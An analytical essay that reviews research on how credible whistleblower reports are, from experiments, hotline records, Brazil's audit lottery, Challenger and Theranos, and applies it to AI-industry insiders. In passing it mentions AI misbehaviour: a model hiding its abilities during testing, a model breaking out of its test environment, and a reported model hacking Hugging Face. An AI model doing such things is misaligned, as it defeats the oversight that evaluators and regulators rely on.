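| Half the detail, then a reply that added nothing | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Half the detail, then silence | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.8 |

Young writes that anonymous reports scored over 32 percentage points lower than named ones, but that figure is the sum of the gaps in all five rows. The average gap is about 6.5 points. Two participants who read the same transcript would typically have differed by about 18 points, so a report's score depended more on who read it than on whether it was anonymous.

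Treating the credibility scores as probabilities gives a rough idea of what 6.5 points would mean to a regulator, although participants were not rating the chance that the allegation was true. The odds are then about 3.7 to 1 for the named reports and 2.6 to 1 for the anonymous ones, so anonymity lowers the likelihood ratio by about 30%. The regulator who went from 10% to 25% on a bare warning would reach about 19% if the same warning were anonymous.

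Nearly half of the credibility gap between anonymous and named employees came from the case in which the employee gave half the detail and then stopped answering. Without that case, the average gap is about 4 points. Named employees who did the same thing were rated no less credible for it, perhaps because an investigator can find a named employee who stops answering, but not an anonymous one.

### Whether conversation closes the gap

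Young was mainly interested in systems that let an investigator question an anonymous employee without learning who it is. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020), apparently the published version of the same experiment, reports that anonymous sources were less credible than named ones in one-way reports but "not statistically different" in two-way ones. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, helped fund the work.

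The dissertation's key test compares anonymous employees who supplied the second half of their story when asked with named employees who sent only one message. The anonymous group scored 5.6 points lower, a gap as large as the one in the table's first row, where nobody conversed. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two groups would score the same. With groups of about 30 people, the true difference could be anything from zero to about 13 points.

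The rest of the table gives more support to the idea that two-way contact helps anonymous employees. The gap averages nearly 11 points in the two versions where the employee sent a single message and under 4 in the three where the employee replied. Even a reply that declined to add anything seems to have helped the anonymous employee. Two-way contact probably reduces the disadvantage of anonymity, but chance could still explain this pattern in an experiment of this size, and nobody can say yet that the disadvantage disappears.

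A better reason for investigators to talk with an anonymous AI employee is that they can ask which log to look at. Once they have the log, the employee's credibility matters much less.

### Doubting a report and paying to check it

Young had predicted that anonymous reports would get less money, but they got an average of about $60,400, compared with $60,900 for named ones. He suggests that participants may have thought the alleged fraud deserved the same investigation whoever reported it. Alternatively, they may have expected an anonymous tip to take more work to investigate, which could have offset the effect of distrust on funding.

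In both Guthrie's experiment and Young's, anonymity reduced belief but did not change the investigation budget. This is sensible, because an accusation that the chief executive is inventing a quarter of the year's revenue is worth checking whether it has a 65% or an 80% chance of being true, just as an inexpensive inspection can be worthwhile when the chance of finding a problem is 1%.

However, Young's participants had an easy choice. Young told them that an investigation typically cost $50,000, that $100,000 remained in the budget, and that no other report would need investigating that month. The only other use for the money was a new compliance programme the following month. An office with forty reports and the staff to pursue five has to rank them, and a discount of a few points could then decide which ones it never investigates. Young proposed an experiment in which investigators must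 divide limited resources among several reports. That would be a much better test of how they triage reports by credibility and urgency.

### When the report implicates the person reading it

Guthrie and colleagues also varied how badly the report reflected on the auditor. In one version, the wrongdoers exploited substantial weaknesses in the company's internal controls, which suggests that internal audit should have caught the problem. In the other, they bypassed the controls, so the auditor was less to blame. Participants found the report about exploited weaknesses less credible but gave it more resources.

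Self-protection seems to have made the auditors unwilling to believe that they had missed something, but they were also unwilling to let the matter go. Rose described a mechanism for this disbelief in the press release for the retracted paper. A director who sees that an allegation threatens his reputation has a reason not to investigate, which makes the allegation seem less credible to him. He then uses its low credibility to justify leaving it alone. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Guthrie's summary cites several studies in which the prospect of losing a client influenced auditors' decisions, so the general idea does not depend on Hunton's data.

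The evidence from this experiment is thin, though. Guthrie's 2008 summary of what appears to be the same study, with 94 participants, reports no significant effect on resources. Only the 2012 paper, with 79 participants, reports the extra money. Participants in the version meant to be more threatening did not report feeling a greater threat to their reputations, although they did feel more responsible for the wrongdoing.

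There is also an innocent explanation. In Guthrie's case, someone had already evaluated the controls that the report called weak. An auditor who has examined a system and passed it has good reason to doubt a stranger who calls it weak, even if her own reputation is not at stake. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need pairs of auditors with the same information about the controls. In each pair, only one auditor would have approved them.

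The same ambiguity would arise at an AI company. Suppose a manager approves a launch, and an engineer then reports that the monitoring never worked. If the manager doesn't believe the report, an observer can't tell from his verdict alone whether he fears for his record or has seen test results that the engineer has not. In either case, someone who has seen the same results as the manager but did not approve the launch is a safer judge.

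### Speakers who argue against their interest

Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have studied how an audience's expectations of a speaker affect persuasion. In an experiment that Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published in 1978, participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. Some participants learned that he had past ties to either industry or environmental groups. Others learned that his audience was either company workers, or environmentalists and people in the tourist trade.

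Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, explains the two suspicions the experiment was meant to raise. A listener suspects knowledge bias when she thinks the speaker's background has distorted what he believes, and reporting bias when she thinks he is telling the audience what it wants to hear. The lawyer was more persuasive when he defied either expectation, by backing the overhaul despite his industrial ties or by backing it in front of the company's own workers.

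When the speaker said what participants expected, the two biases reduced his credibility in different ways. Participants thought the lawyer who pleased his audience was insincere. They thought the former environmental advocate was sincere but, as with costly signals, this was not enough to persuade them, because they believed his past had skewed his view of the facts. The result also suggests a problem for people who leave safety teams, since many listeners expect a safety researcher to be worried. The same warning from someone in the sales department would probably persuade them more.

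The effect is not reliable. Wood lists around ten studies that fit the pattern, but also a few in which it did not appear. In one of these, from 1968, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them just as well as a speaker they had no expectations about.

In an experiment by Manes (2019), 155 people read an argument for or against placing a contaminated site under Superfund, the US federal clean-up programme. The source was either the project manager of the company responsible for the pollution or the president of a local environmental group. Both sources changed more minds when they argued against their own side, but the manager gained trust by doing so while the environmentalist lost it. Perhaps people suspect that a campaigner who takes the polluter's side has been bribed or pressured. An AI company's employee who warns about its product resembles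 the manager and should gain trust. A well-known AI critic who declares a new model safe resembles the environmentalist and might persuade people while losing their trust.

### Motives and complicity

*Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022) also tested whether a whistleblower's motives and involvement in the wrongdoing affect how people judge them. University alumni and members of American fraternities and sororities read about whistleblowers who were altruistic or selfish, and complicit or innocent. Both groups found the innocent whistleblowers more credible. The fraternity and sorority members also found the altruistic whistleblowers more credible, likeable and legitimate than the selfish ones.

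The finding about complicity probably doesn't contradict the rule that claims against the speaker's own interest deserve extra belief, because the study measured credibility as goodwill, trustworthiness and competence, which are opinions of the speaker. An engineer who says "I disabled the monitor myself, on instructions" is speaking against his own interest and also knows exactly what happened, so his account should deserve more belief than a bystander's. Someone can think less of him for what he did and still be sure that he did it.

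Investigators who let the first judgement influence the second will undervalue some of their best witnesses, because the people in an AI company who know most about a missing safeguard often include those who agreed to do without it.

### Who delivers a warning about AI

No experiment published since 2024 appears to have given people the same warning about AI risk while varying whether it came from an employee, an executive or an academic. This gap is surprising, given how much people have argued over the motives of insiders such as Coxon, and an online survey could fill it cheaply.

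The nearest substitute is an experiment on AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed American adults a short text about either the environmental benefits of AI or its energy costs, attributed to either a scientist or the news media. The sample of 2,142 people included a control group that read nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

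The rating depended heavily on the content of the news and hardly at all on the messenger. Bad news lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the media. Good news from either raised it by 20 to 21 points. The messenger affected only one of the study's many outcomes, which was how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI.

This result should not reassure an AI employee who hopes that people will judge the message and ignore the speaker. The journalists in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger had secret knowledge or a grievance against an employer, and readers could look up the electricity use of data centres. An insider's warning about an unreleased model differs on all these points, and each difference gives the listener more reason to care who is speaking.

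Opinion research offers only hints. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, polled Americans about who should determine its development, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies ranked highest, and AI companies came fourth. That question concerns authority, and people may well believe an employee who breaks with a company they would not put in charge. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that recorded participants' reactions to messages about AI risk. The main finding was that one order of topics worked on conservatives and liberals alike, starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving to the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, and ending with catastrophe.

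### What the designs cannot show

None of the fraud experiments can show whether investigators believe the right reports. The Vitrum case is fictional, so a participant who gave the anonymous report a 60 was no more accurate than one who gave it a 90. If anonymous reports are false more often than named ones, a discount of 6.5 points might be too small, and if they are true just as often, any discount is a mistake. An experimenter could test this accuracy by giving participants reports from closed cases, some confirmed and some refuted, and scoring how well they tell them apart.

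The participants also risked nothing. They spent imaginary money, could not anger a chief executive, and knew that a researcher would read their answers. These conditions gave compliance officers every reason to follow the manual, so the finding that professionals fund anonymous reports as generously as named ones may make them look more even-handed than they are at work.

Anonymity is more complete in these scenarios than in most real cases. In a team of six, an investigator can often guess who wrote an unsigned report. An unnamed source in a newspaper story about an AI company is usually anonymous only to readers, since the reporter knows the source and has had a chance to judge them.

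The participants' skill is the hardest part of Young's experiment to generalize to AI. They were skilled consultants who had three years of Vitrum's accounts and a chart of its management. Backdated sales leave invoices, shipping papers and a freight company's own records, so an experienced accountant who reads the allegation knows how she would test it. That may be why anonymity reduced the report's credibility so little. A legislator's aide who reads that an unreleased model conceals its abilities during testing does not know how to test the claim. She may judge it by the source's name, rank and motives instead, and in that case anonymity would hurt an AI insider's credibility more than it hurt that of Vitrum's accountant.

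## What records of real reports show

Unlike the fictional Vitrum case, real reports have outcomes, and several researchers have collected them in bulk.

The largest collection of reports comes from NAVEX Global, a company that runs reporting hotlines for other firms. Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than 2 million reports made to over 1,000 publicly traded US companies between 2004 and 2017. They compared second-hand reports with first-hand ones, made by people who took part in an event or saw it. This distinction became a political issue in 2019, when President Trump mocked a complaint about one of his phone calls because the whistleblower had only second-hand information. Until shortly before then, an official form for US intelligence staff had stated that a complaint needed reliable first-hand information to count as credible.

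Contrary to what that form assumed, Stubben and Welch found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one, meaning that they reviewed it and upheld it. The two professors give this figure in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If managers upheld 30% of first-hand reports, for example, they would uphold about 44% of second-hand ones. A summary of Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) gives the difference as "nearly twice as likely", well above the professors' own figure.

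### Why second-hand reports do well

The main explanation is that few people file petty complaints on somebody else's behalf. Hardly anyone reports a colleague for moving another person's stapler, though an office worker may report it if the stapler is his own. Daniel Garen, a former compliance officer at Siemens, told Stubben and Welch that "people don't submit petty or selfish secondhand accounts".

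Welch gives two more reasons in an article for CFO: people who pass on a concern have usually checked it a little first, and people directly involved sometimes keep quiet about real problems because they fear retaliation. Second-hand reports are less common. Where the records showed how the reporter knew, 44.3% came from someone directly involved, 20.6% from a witness and just under 15% from a second-hand source.

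Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) notes, however, that "second-hand" reporters include people who came across evidence of misconduct by accident without seeing the act. An engineer who found an access log in a shared folder proving that a test never ran would count as second-hand, but her evidence could be checked, which would make her a better source than many participants. The 47.7% figure combines reports like hers with reports of overheard conversations, so it can't show how well hearsay does by itself.

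The two kinds of report also tend to concern different things. First-hand reports more often allege harassment or discrimination, while second-hand reports more often concern accounting and business integrity. A spoken insult often leaves no written record, unlike a false invoice. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, explain that NAVEX did not let them read anything the reporters had written, so they could match similar reports only by broad category. Of the reports in that study, 54.9% were about personnel matters, 8.1% about workplace safety and 0.7% about accounting.

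### Management as the judge

The outcome in these records is a manager's opinion about whether a report is "substantiated", and the manager works for the accused company. Stubben and Welch point out that management may see a hotline as a liability because it creates a digital trail that a court could demand.

Some companies make it hard to report misconduct. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, sent four invented inquiries about misconduct to nearly 250 firms and found that one-fifth had some impediment, such as a disconnected telephone line or an email address that bounced. Firms that regulators had recently punished and that likely had weaknesses in their internal controls were more inclined to discourage anonymity.

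Managers' opinions could produce the whole 47.7% gap even if both kinds of report were equally accurate. Suppose a company receives 100 reports of each kind, half of them true. If managers uphold 30 of the true second-hand reports but only 20 of the true first-hand ones, because they suspect first-hand reporters of wanting something for themselves, second-hand reports will look 50% more reliable.

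There is some evidence that managers do think this way. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) added a series of experiments to the hotline records. Managers in the experiments found first-hand reports less credible than second-hand ones, assuming that an employee reporting first-hand might be acting out of self-interest and that people would pass along only legitimate concerns. They also seem unaware that they do this, since managers claim to trust first-hand accounts more, according to the Harvard Business Review summary. The professors had first presented the 47.7% as a measure of how credible the reports were, but the later paper presents it as a measure of how credible managers found them.

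Lawsuits and fines are a better check because managers don't decide them. Companies that received more second-hand reports from employees had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements the following year, and those that received more second-hand reports from outsiders had lower government fines. Welch found no such pattern for first-hand reports. This suggests that the second-hand reports contained useful information, although another explanation may be that well-run companies attract more of them and get sued less for other reasons.

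### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Hotline records contain almost nothing about the people who report. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases in detail, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews and press coverage. Where they couldn't establish a fact for every case, they gave a range, counting the unknown cases first as "no" and then as "yes".

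| What the whistleblowers had in common | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90%, of whom about 80% were mid-level staff or executives |
| Understood the general scope of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Were complicit in it | 20–33% |
| Had some moral motive | At least 87% |
| Were partly moved by a grudge | At least 33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
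| Made their first report to an outsider | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |

This table includes only people whose reports succeeded. Beri and Baker warn that their sample therefore can't show that a warning will succeed if it comes from a senior insider who gives her name and goes to the press.

A third of these successful whistleblowers held a grudge, but whether a grudge should make a receiver more doubtful also depends on how common grudges are among people whose warnings failed or were false. If two-thirds of those people held one, a grudge halves the odds that a warning belongs with the successes; if only a sixth did, it doubles them. Similarly, 90% of the successful whistleblowers were insiders, but perhaps 90% of the failures were too, in which case being an insider wouldn't change the odds. The ten successful whistleblowers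 with grudges do establish that someone can be bitter about an employer and right about it.

The sample also favors famous cases. Beri and Baker attribute the low rate of anonymity largely to this, because a named person makes a better news story. They also note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, classed 62% of its whistleblowers as insiders, well below 90%.

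The drift towards outsiders probably also reflects how the sample was chosen. Between their first report and their last, many of the 30 gave up on their own organisations, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Managers and boards may be poor listeners, but the sample leaves out employers who listened. An engineer whose manager believes her report of a fault and repairs it that week doesn't end up on a list of notable whistleblowers.

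### Frauds that came to light

A study can avoid some of these problems by starting from the wrongdoing and working back to whoever exposed it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales did this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They took shareholder lawsuits against large US companies between 1996 and 2004, removed those that looked frivolous, and kept 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set each scandal in motion. The public often remembers someone else. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with setting the Enron scandal in motion, though Sherron Watkins is known as the whistleblower.

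Companies exposed 64 of the frauds themselves. Of the other 152, employees revealed 26, or 17%, more than any other group. Auditors revealed 16 and the SEC 10, although catching fraud is much closer to their job. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered.

Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around these revelations, which suggests that investors believed them, but the way the sample was selected again guarantees much of that result. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops. If an employee had exposed a real fraud and the share price had not fallen, there would probably have been no suit and no entry in the data. The courts did not confirm that the accusers were right, because the companies settled before any verdict, usually without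 admitting anything.

Reputation seems to matter, at least among professionals. Half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were on an annual list of top-ranked analysts, compared with about 10% of the other analysts covering the same companies. The *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* revealed 10 of the 11 frauds exposed by daily newspapers. Dyck and colleagues suggest that an accusation may be credible only from someone who already has a reputation. But the best analysts may also find more fraud, and sources may take their best material to the biggest papers. There is no comparable figure for employees.

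The most quoted result links whistleblowing to financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals that a company cheated the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This applies mostly in industries that bill the government, such as healthcare. Employees revealed 7 of 17 healthcare frauds (41%), but only 19 of 135 frauds elsewhere (14%). Consistent with this, Stubben and Welch later found in hotline data that the share of internal reports about accounting declined after 2010, when Congress began to offer rewards for reporting such matters outside the company.

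There is only weak evidence on whether rewards also attract false reports, which is the more important question for anyone deciding what to believe. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of suits were frivolous in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471), and concluded that rewards had done no harm. But chance could easily produce a difference of this size. A more serious problem is that shareholders' lawyers brought these suits, so the number of frivolous ones does not measure how many employees made false accusations in the hope of a reward.

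### Brazil's audit lottery

None of these records tests the theory of retaliation, in which employees stay silent because an inspection would reveal them as the source. Brazil accidentally created something close to a test. From 2003, the federal audit agency chose municipalities by national lottery, 50 to 60 at a time, and sent auditors to investigate how each had spent federal money (Muço 2025, *Measuring Corruption from Text Data*). Residents and officials could also complain to the agency, anonymously or by name, but Brazil had no specific law protecting whistleblowers.

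In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Muço matched the lottery dates to complaints filed between 2000 and 2012. As soon as the agency announced that it would audit a municipality, the likelihood of a complaint from there rose to three or four times its previous average. Anonymous complaints jumped too. Since a lottery picked the municipalities, the complaints can't have caused the audits.

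Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model predicts a rise like this, because when auditors are certain to come, a corrupt mayor can't infer from their visit whether anyone talked. But Muço notes that people may also think a complaint is more likely to be heard when auditors are about to visit. Both explanations predict the same rise, and the data don't distinguish between them. A better test would hold back some complaints until the auditors had left, and tell residents so in advance. If people still complained more, deniability would be the likelier cause.

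Some of the extra complaints could have been false, since a mayor's rivals could use an audit to smear him. In the three months after an announcement, the monthly chance of a complaint rose by about 2 percentage points in the least corrupt third of municipalities and about 5 points in the most corrupt third, as one would expect if people were mostly reporting real misconduct. The comparison is somewhat circular, though, because Muço measures corruption by the number of irregularities, pages, lines and photographs in the auditors' reports, and an accurate complaint would help auditors find more to write about.

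An AI regulator could copy the lottery, but with so few companies it would have to draw lots among teams, products or safety procedures. It would also want to use the reports it receives, but preserving deniability limits how much it can act on them. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study a regulator that sometimes audits the most-reported target and otherwise picks at random. Suppose there are ten targets, and the regulator promises that any test a company applies to the pattern of audits will detect a given report at most 5 percentage points more often than it raises a false alarm. Under this policy, the regulator can then select the most-reported target at most 15% of the time, compared with 10% if it always picked at random.

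Richter and Kusner get better results by adding random noise to a running count of reports and auditing the target with the highest total. This works well only when one target has many more reports than any other, and warnings about AI will more often arrive one at a time. The 20% and 60% inspection rates in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example differ by 40 percentage points, a large gap by the same strict standard, so they protect the employee mainly by making the manager worse off if he carries out his threat.

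### Hearsay and anonymity outside the laboratory

The hotline records seem to contradict decades of psychology research, in which stories become less accurate with each retelling. Both can be true, because experimenters give everyone the same story to repeat, while people using a hotline choose what to report. Retelling still makes each account a little less accurate, but people leave out many accounts that aren't worth reporting.

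How far this carries over to AI depends on what other reports the receiver gets. A second-hand report stands out when most first-hand reports are personal grievances. But an engineer who says she watched a model break out of its test environment is not airing a personal grievance, so a receiver has no reason to prefer the account of a colleague who heard about it from her.

The records provide less evidence about anonymity than they appear to. Beri and Baker's 13% figure is of little use for understanding ordinary whistleblowers. The employee stayed unnamed in 37% of the cases that Dyck and colleagues examined, but receivers believed a stranger less often than that. Of the ten unnamed sources, two were letters from unknown writers, and several were unions or whole accounting departments known to the people they dealt with.

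Brazil's agency assesses every anonymous complaint that contains enough specifics, much as Young's participants paid to investigate anonymous reports even though they trusted them slightly less than named ones. But none of these studies compares how often named and anonymous reports turn out to be true, so they can't show whether laboratory participants discount anonymous reports by the right amount. NAVEX's clients record whether a reporter gave a name and what the review concluded. Comparing those records would be a start, though management would again be judging reports about its own organization.

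## Five earlier warnings from technical insiders

For a handful of famous warnings, official inquiries, court files and declassified papers record what the insider said, what else the receiver knew at the time, and what changed the receiver's mind. Hotline databases rarely include these details. The five warnings compared here came from technical insiders describing dangers that outsiders couldn't see, in a rocket, a blood-testing machine, a surveillance agency and two weapons programmes. Four were substantially true, and the fifth, which was false, helped make the case for a war.

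### Challenger: believed for two hours

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Utah engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch pad might fall to 18°F overnight. Two rubber-like O-rings in each joint between a booster's segments held back hot gas from the burning fuel. The engineers feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold rings to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

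Their evidence came mostly from a launch a year earlier, after another cold spell, when the rings were at a calculated 53°F. Gas had blown past the main ring on two joints and blackened the grease behind it. On a conference call that evening, they presented this history and their bench tests to NASA, and Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch either. The warning had succeeded at that point, because the engineers' own managers believed it and had passed it on to the customer.

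A little over two hours after the call began, Thiokol recommended launching. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes the discussion. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the problem. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had been much worse, but when pressed for numbers he had none and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Larry Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's earlier recommendation not to launch, but wouldn't launch over its objection.

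Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call and took thirty. Arnold Thompson, who supervised work on the rocket casings, sketched the joint again on a pad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease. Each man stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision among themselves. According to Boisjoly, no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission found that the cause was the failure of the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster.

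Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. If the evidence justified a 10% chance that a seal would fail, a manager who required proof of safety would cancel the launch and one who required proof of danger would go ahead, though both had read the evidence correctly. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that proof of danger didn't exist. Five of the six joints of this kind held in the cold, so anyone who claimed to have proved that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

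Not everyone on the call agreed that the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol's Brian Russell thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Mason testified that it made little difference to him that Hardy was appalled. All of this testimony came after the disaster, from people who had reason to remember themselves as either overruled or reasonable. The charts and the signed fax recommending launch date from before the disaster, and they show that Thiokol reversed its recommendation within one evening on the same data.

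NASA also had a history of alarms that were not followed by disaster. After an earlier flight damaged a backup ring, the agency placed a formal constraint on launches from July 1985, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. All six returned safely, but that was less reassuring than it must have seemed. Even if each flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would have been a 53% chance of all six returning safely.

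The engineers' proposed remedy may also have hurt their case. In the first, informal call that afternoon, Thiokol favored a short delay, until noon or later on launch day. By evening it was proposing a minimum temperature of 53°F. Mulloy saw this as a new rule, introduced on the eve of a launch after 24 flights without one, and said that under it NASA might not fly until April. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, argued against the launch that night but testified that he could see why NASA took issue with 53°F. He could never see why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the limit to which he understood the motor was qualified. A request to wait for 40°F would have rested on NASA's own paperwork and would still have ruled out a launch at the predicted temperatures.

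The officials with the final say never heard any of this. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, considered the question settled at their level and did not mention it to Arnold Aldrich or Jesse Moore, who stood above them in the launch chain. William Lucas, the director of their NASA centre, heard at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol had been concerned and that the matter was resolved. He told the commission that he would have objected had he known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. That is easy to say in hindsight, but the summary he got left out the most informative part of the warning, which was how many of the people who understood the joint agreed with it.

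Both receivers of the warning had an interest in launching, since NASA had a schedule to keep and Thiokol had NASA as a customer. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at the urging of NASA's Marshall centre, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

### Would a better chart have saved the crew?

Some people blame the engineers for how they presented the case. The best-known critic is Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, who examined the 13 charts that Thiokol sent to NASA in his book *Visual Explanations*. No single chart showed damage against temperature across the flights. The charts left out 92% of the temperature data, including the temperatures of 17 launches without ring erosion, which readers needed to see that damage was concentrated in cold launches. Tufte drew the missing chart as a scatterplot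 and wrote that with it "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". His view spread widely, and AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* states that the chart would have saved the astronauts.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn Tufte's chart. They knew the temperature of the rings on only two flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures, along with a long list of other data that might explain the damage, and received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because the rings warm up slowly. On the cold flight of January 1985, the air had reached 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F. Tufte's horizontal axis mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures.

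They also object to his vertical axis, which sums erosion, heating and escaping gas into one damage score. The engineers were worried specifically that a cold ring might never seal. Hot gas blows past an unsealed ring and erodes the rubber much faster than it would if the ring had sealed.

Robison and colleagues make the stronger argument about what the engineers knew, though Boisjoly, one of those colleagues, was defending his own conduct. Tufte has a better case than they allow that a better chart would have worked. The most damaging objection that night was that gas had escaped on a warm flight, and a display of all the flights would have answered it. The evidence against Tufte is that Lund and Kilminster had already accepted the engineers' argument with the bad charts in front of them. They gave it up after their customer complained, though by then nobody had shown them new data that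 made a real joint look safe in the cold.

Tufte's critics might have made more of one exhibit. In early 1985 Thompson compressed a ring between two plates, pulled the plates slightly apart at various temperatures and timed how long the ring lost contact.

| Temperature of the ring | How long it lost contact |
|---|---|
| 100°F | Not at all |
| 75°F | 2.4 seconds |
| 50°F | More than 10 minutes |

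This test shows a mechanism, which two flights cannot. But it also implies that the rings should have leaked badly at 75°F, and the one flight known to have been at that temperature had only a small puff of gas. Full-size motors fired on the ground at 47°F to 50°F had also sealed properly. Because the evidence was mixed, it mattered a lot who had the burden of proof.

### Theranos: two juniors and an inspector

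Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, sold blood tests that needed only a drop from a pricked finger. Erika Cheung joined its laboratory straight from college. Part of her job was quality control, which meant running samples of known concentration through the company's machine, the Edison, and checking that the results matched. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), she testified that about one in four of these checks failed, and company documents supported her account of how often they failed.

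Her colleague Tyler Shultz had found another problem. KQED reports that results varied widely when the laboratory retested the same blood, and that Shultz said the company discarded outlying values from its validation reports. On 11 April 2014 he emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. She passed the message to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who belittled Shultz's grasp of basic mathematics, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*.

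Shultz had an advantage that hardly any junior employee has, because his grandfather George Shultz, a former Secretary of State, sat on the board. Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016) describes how he warned his grandfather and how their relationship suffered. MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial* reports that he and Cheung also presented their concerns to George Shultz over dinner. Cheung went to colleagues, managers, an executive and a board member, all of whom rebuffed her, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

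Holmes and Balwani, whose company depended on the machine, appear to have been no more receptive to warnings from senior employees than to those from the two junior ones. Adam Rosendorff, a doctor with years of experience running a hospital laboratory, came to doubt the accuracy of the tests while he was Theranos's laboratory director. The Ninth Circuit records that Holmes and Balwani dismissed employees' concerns or shifted the blame. Kingshuk Das took over the laboratory in 2016 with the task of answering the regulator's criticisms. When he told Holmes that the machines had apparently never worked, she blamed the laboratory's controls.

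The warning had more effect once it reached someone with no stake in the product. Shultz complained under an alias to New York officials in 2014. In September 2015 a former employee, later identified as Cheung, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. According to Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015), the complaint alleged that managers told staff to keep testing patients with devices whose accuracy was in doubt. CMS inspectors finished their on-site work on 20 November, and on 25 January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. That was about four months after Cheung's letter and 21 months after Shultz's email to Holmes.

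Inspectors did not have to trust Cheung, because the quality-control records were in the building. The records showed that 29% of the checks on the company's own devices in October 2014 fell outside the range Theranos considered acceptable, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2016). This is close to Cheung's figure of one in four, but she gave hers at trial, years after the inspectors' figure was public. The match would be more convincing if she had put her figure in writing before then.

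The company's reply was vaguer than the complaint. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) lists exhibits that Theranos had cited but not included in its submission. For several deficiencies, Theranos had written "No patient impact is expected" without showing how it knew. Das later reviewed the data and found a possible effect on patients for every test the Edison had ever reported. When an accusation is true and someone is able to check it, a listener should expect the accuser to be precise and the accused to be vague.

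The inspection confirmed the insiders' central claim but not all of their allegations. Theranos pointed out in a statement that CMS had issued no findings on several of them, including "cheating" in proficiency tests, the outside exams that laboratories must pass. The lack of findings doesn't clear the company, since inspectors may not have pursued those allegations.

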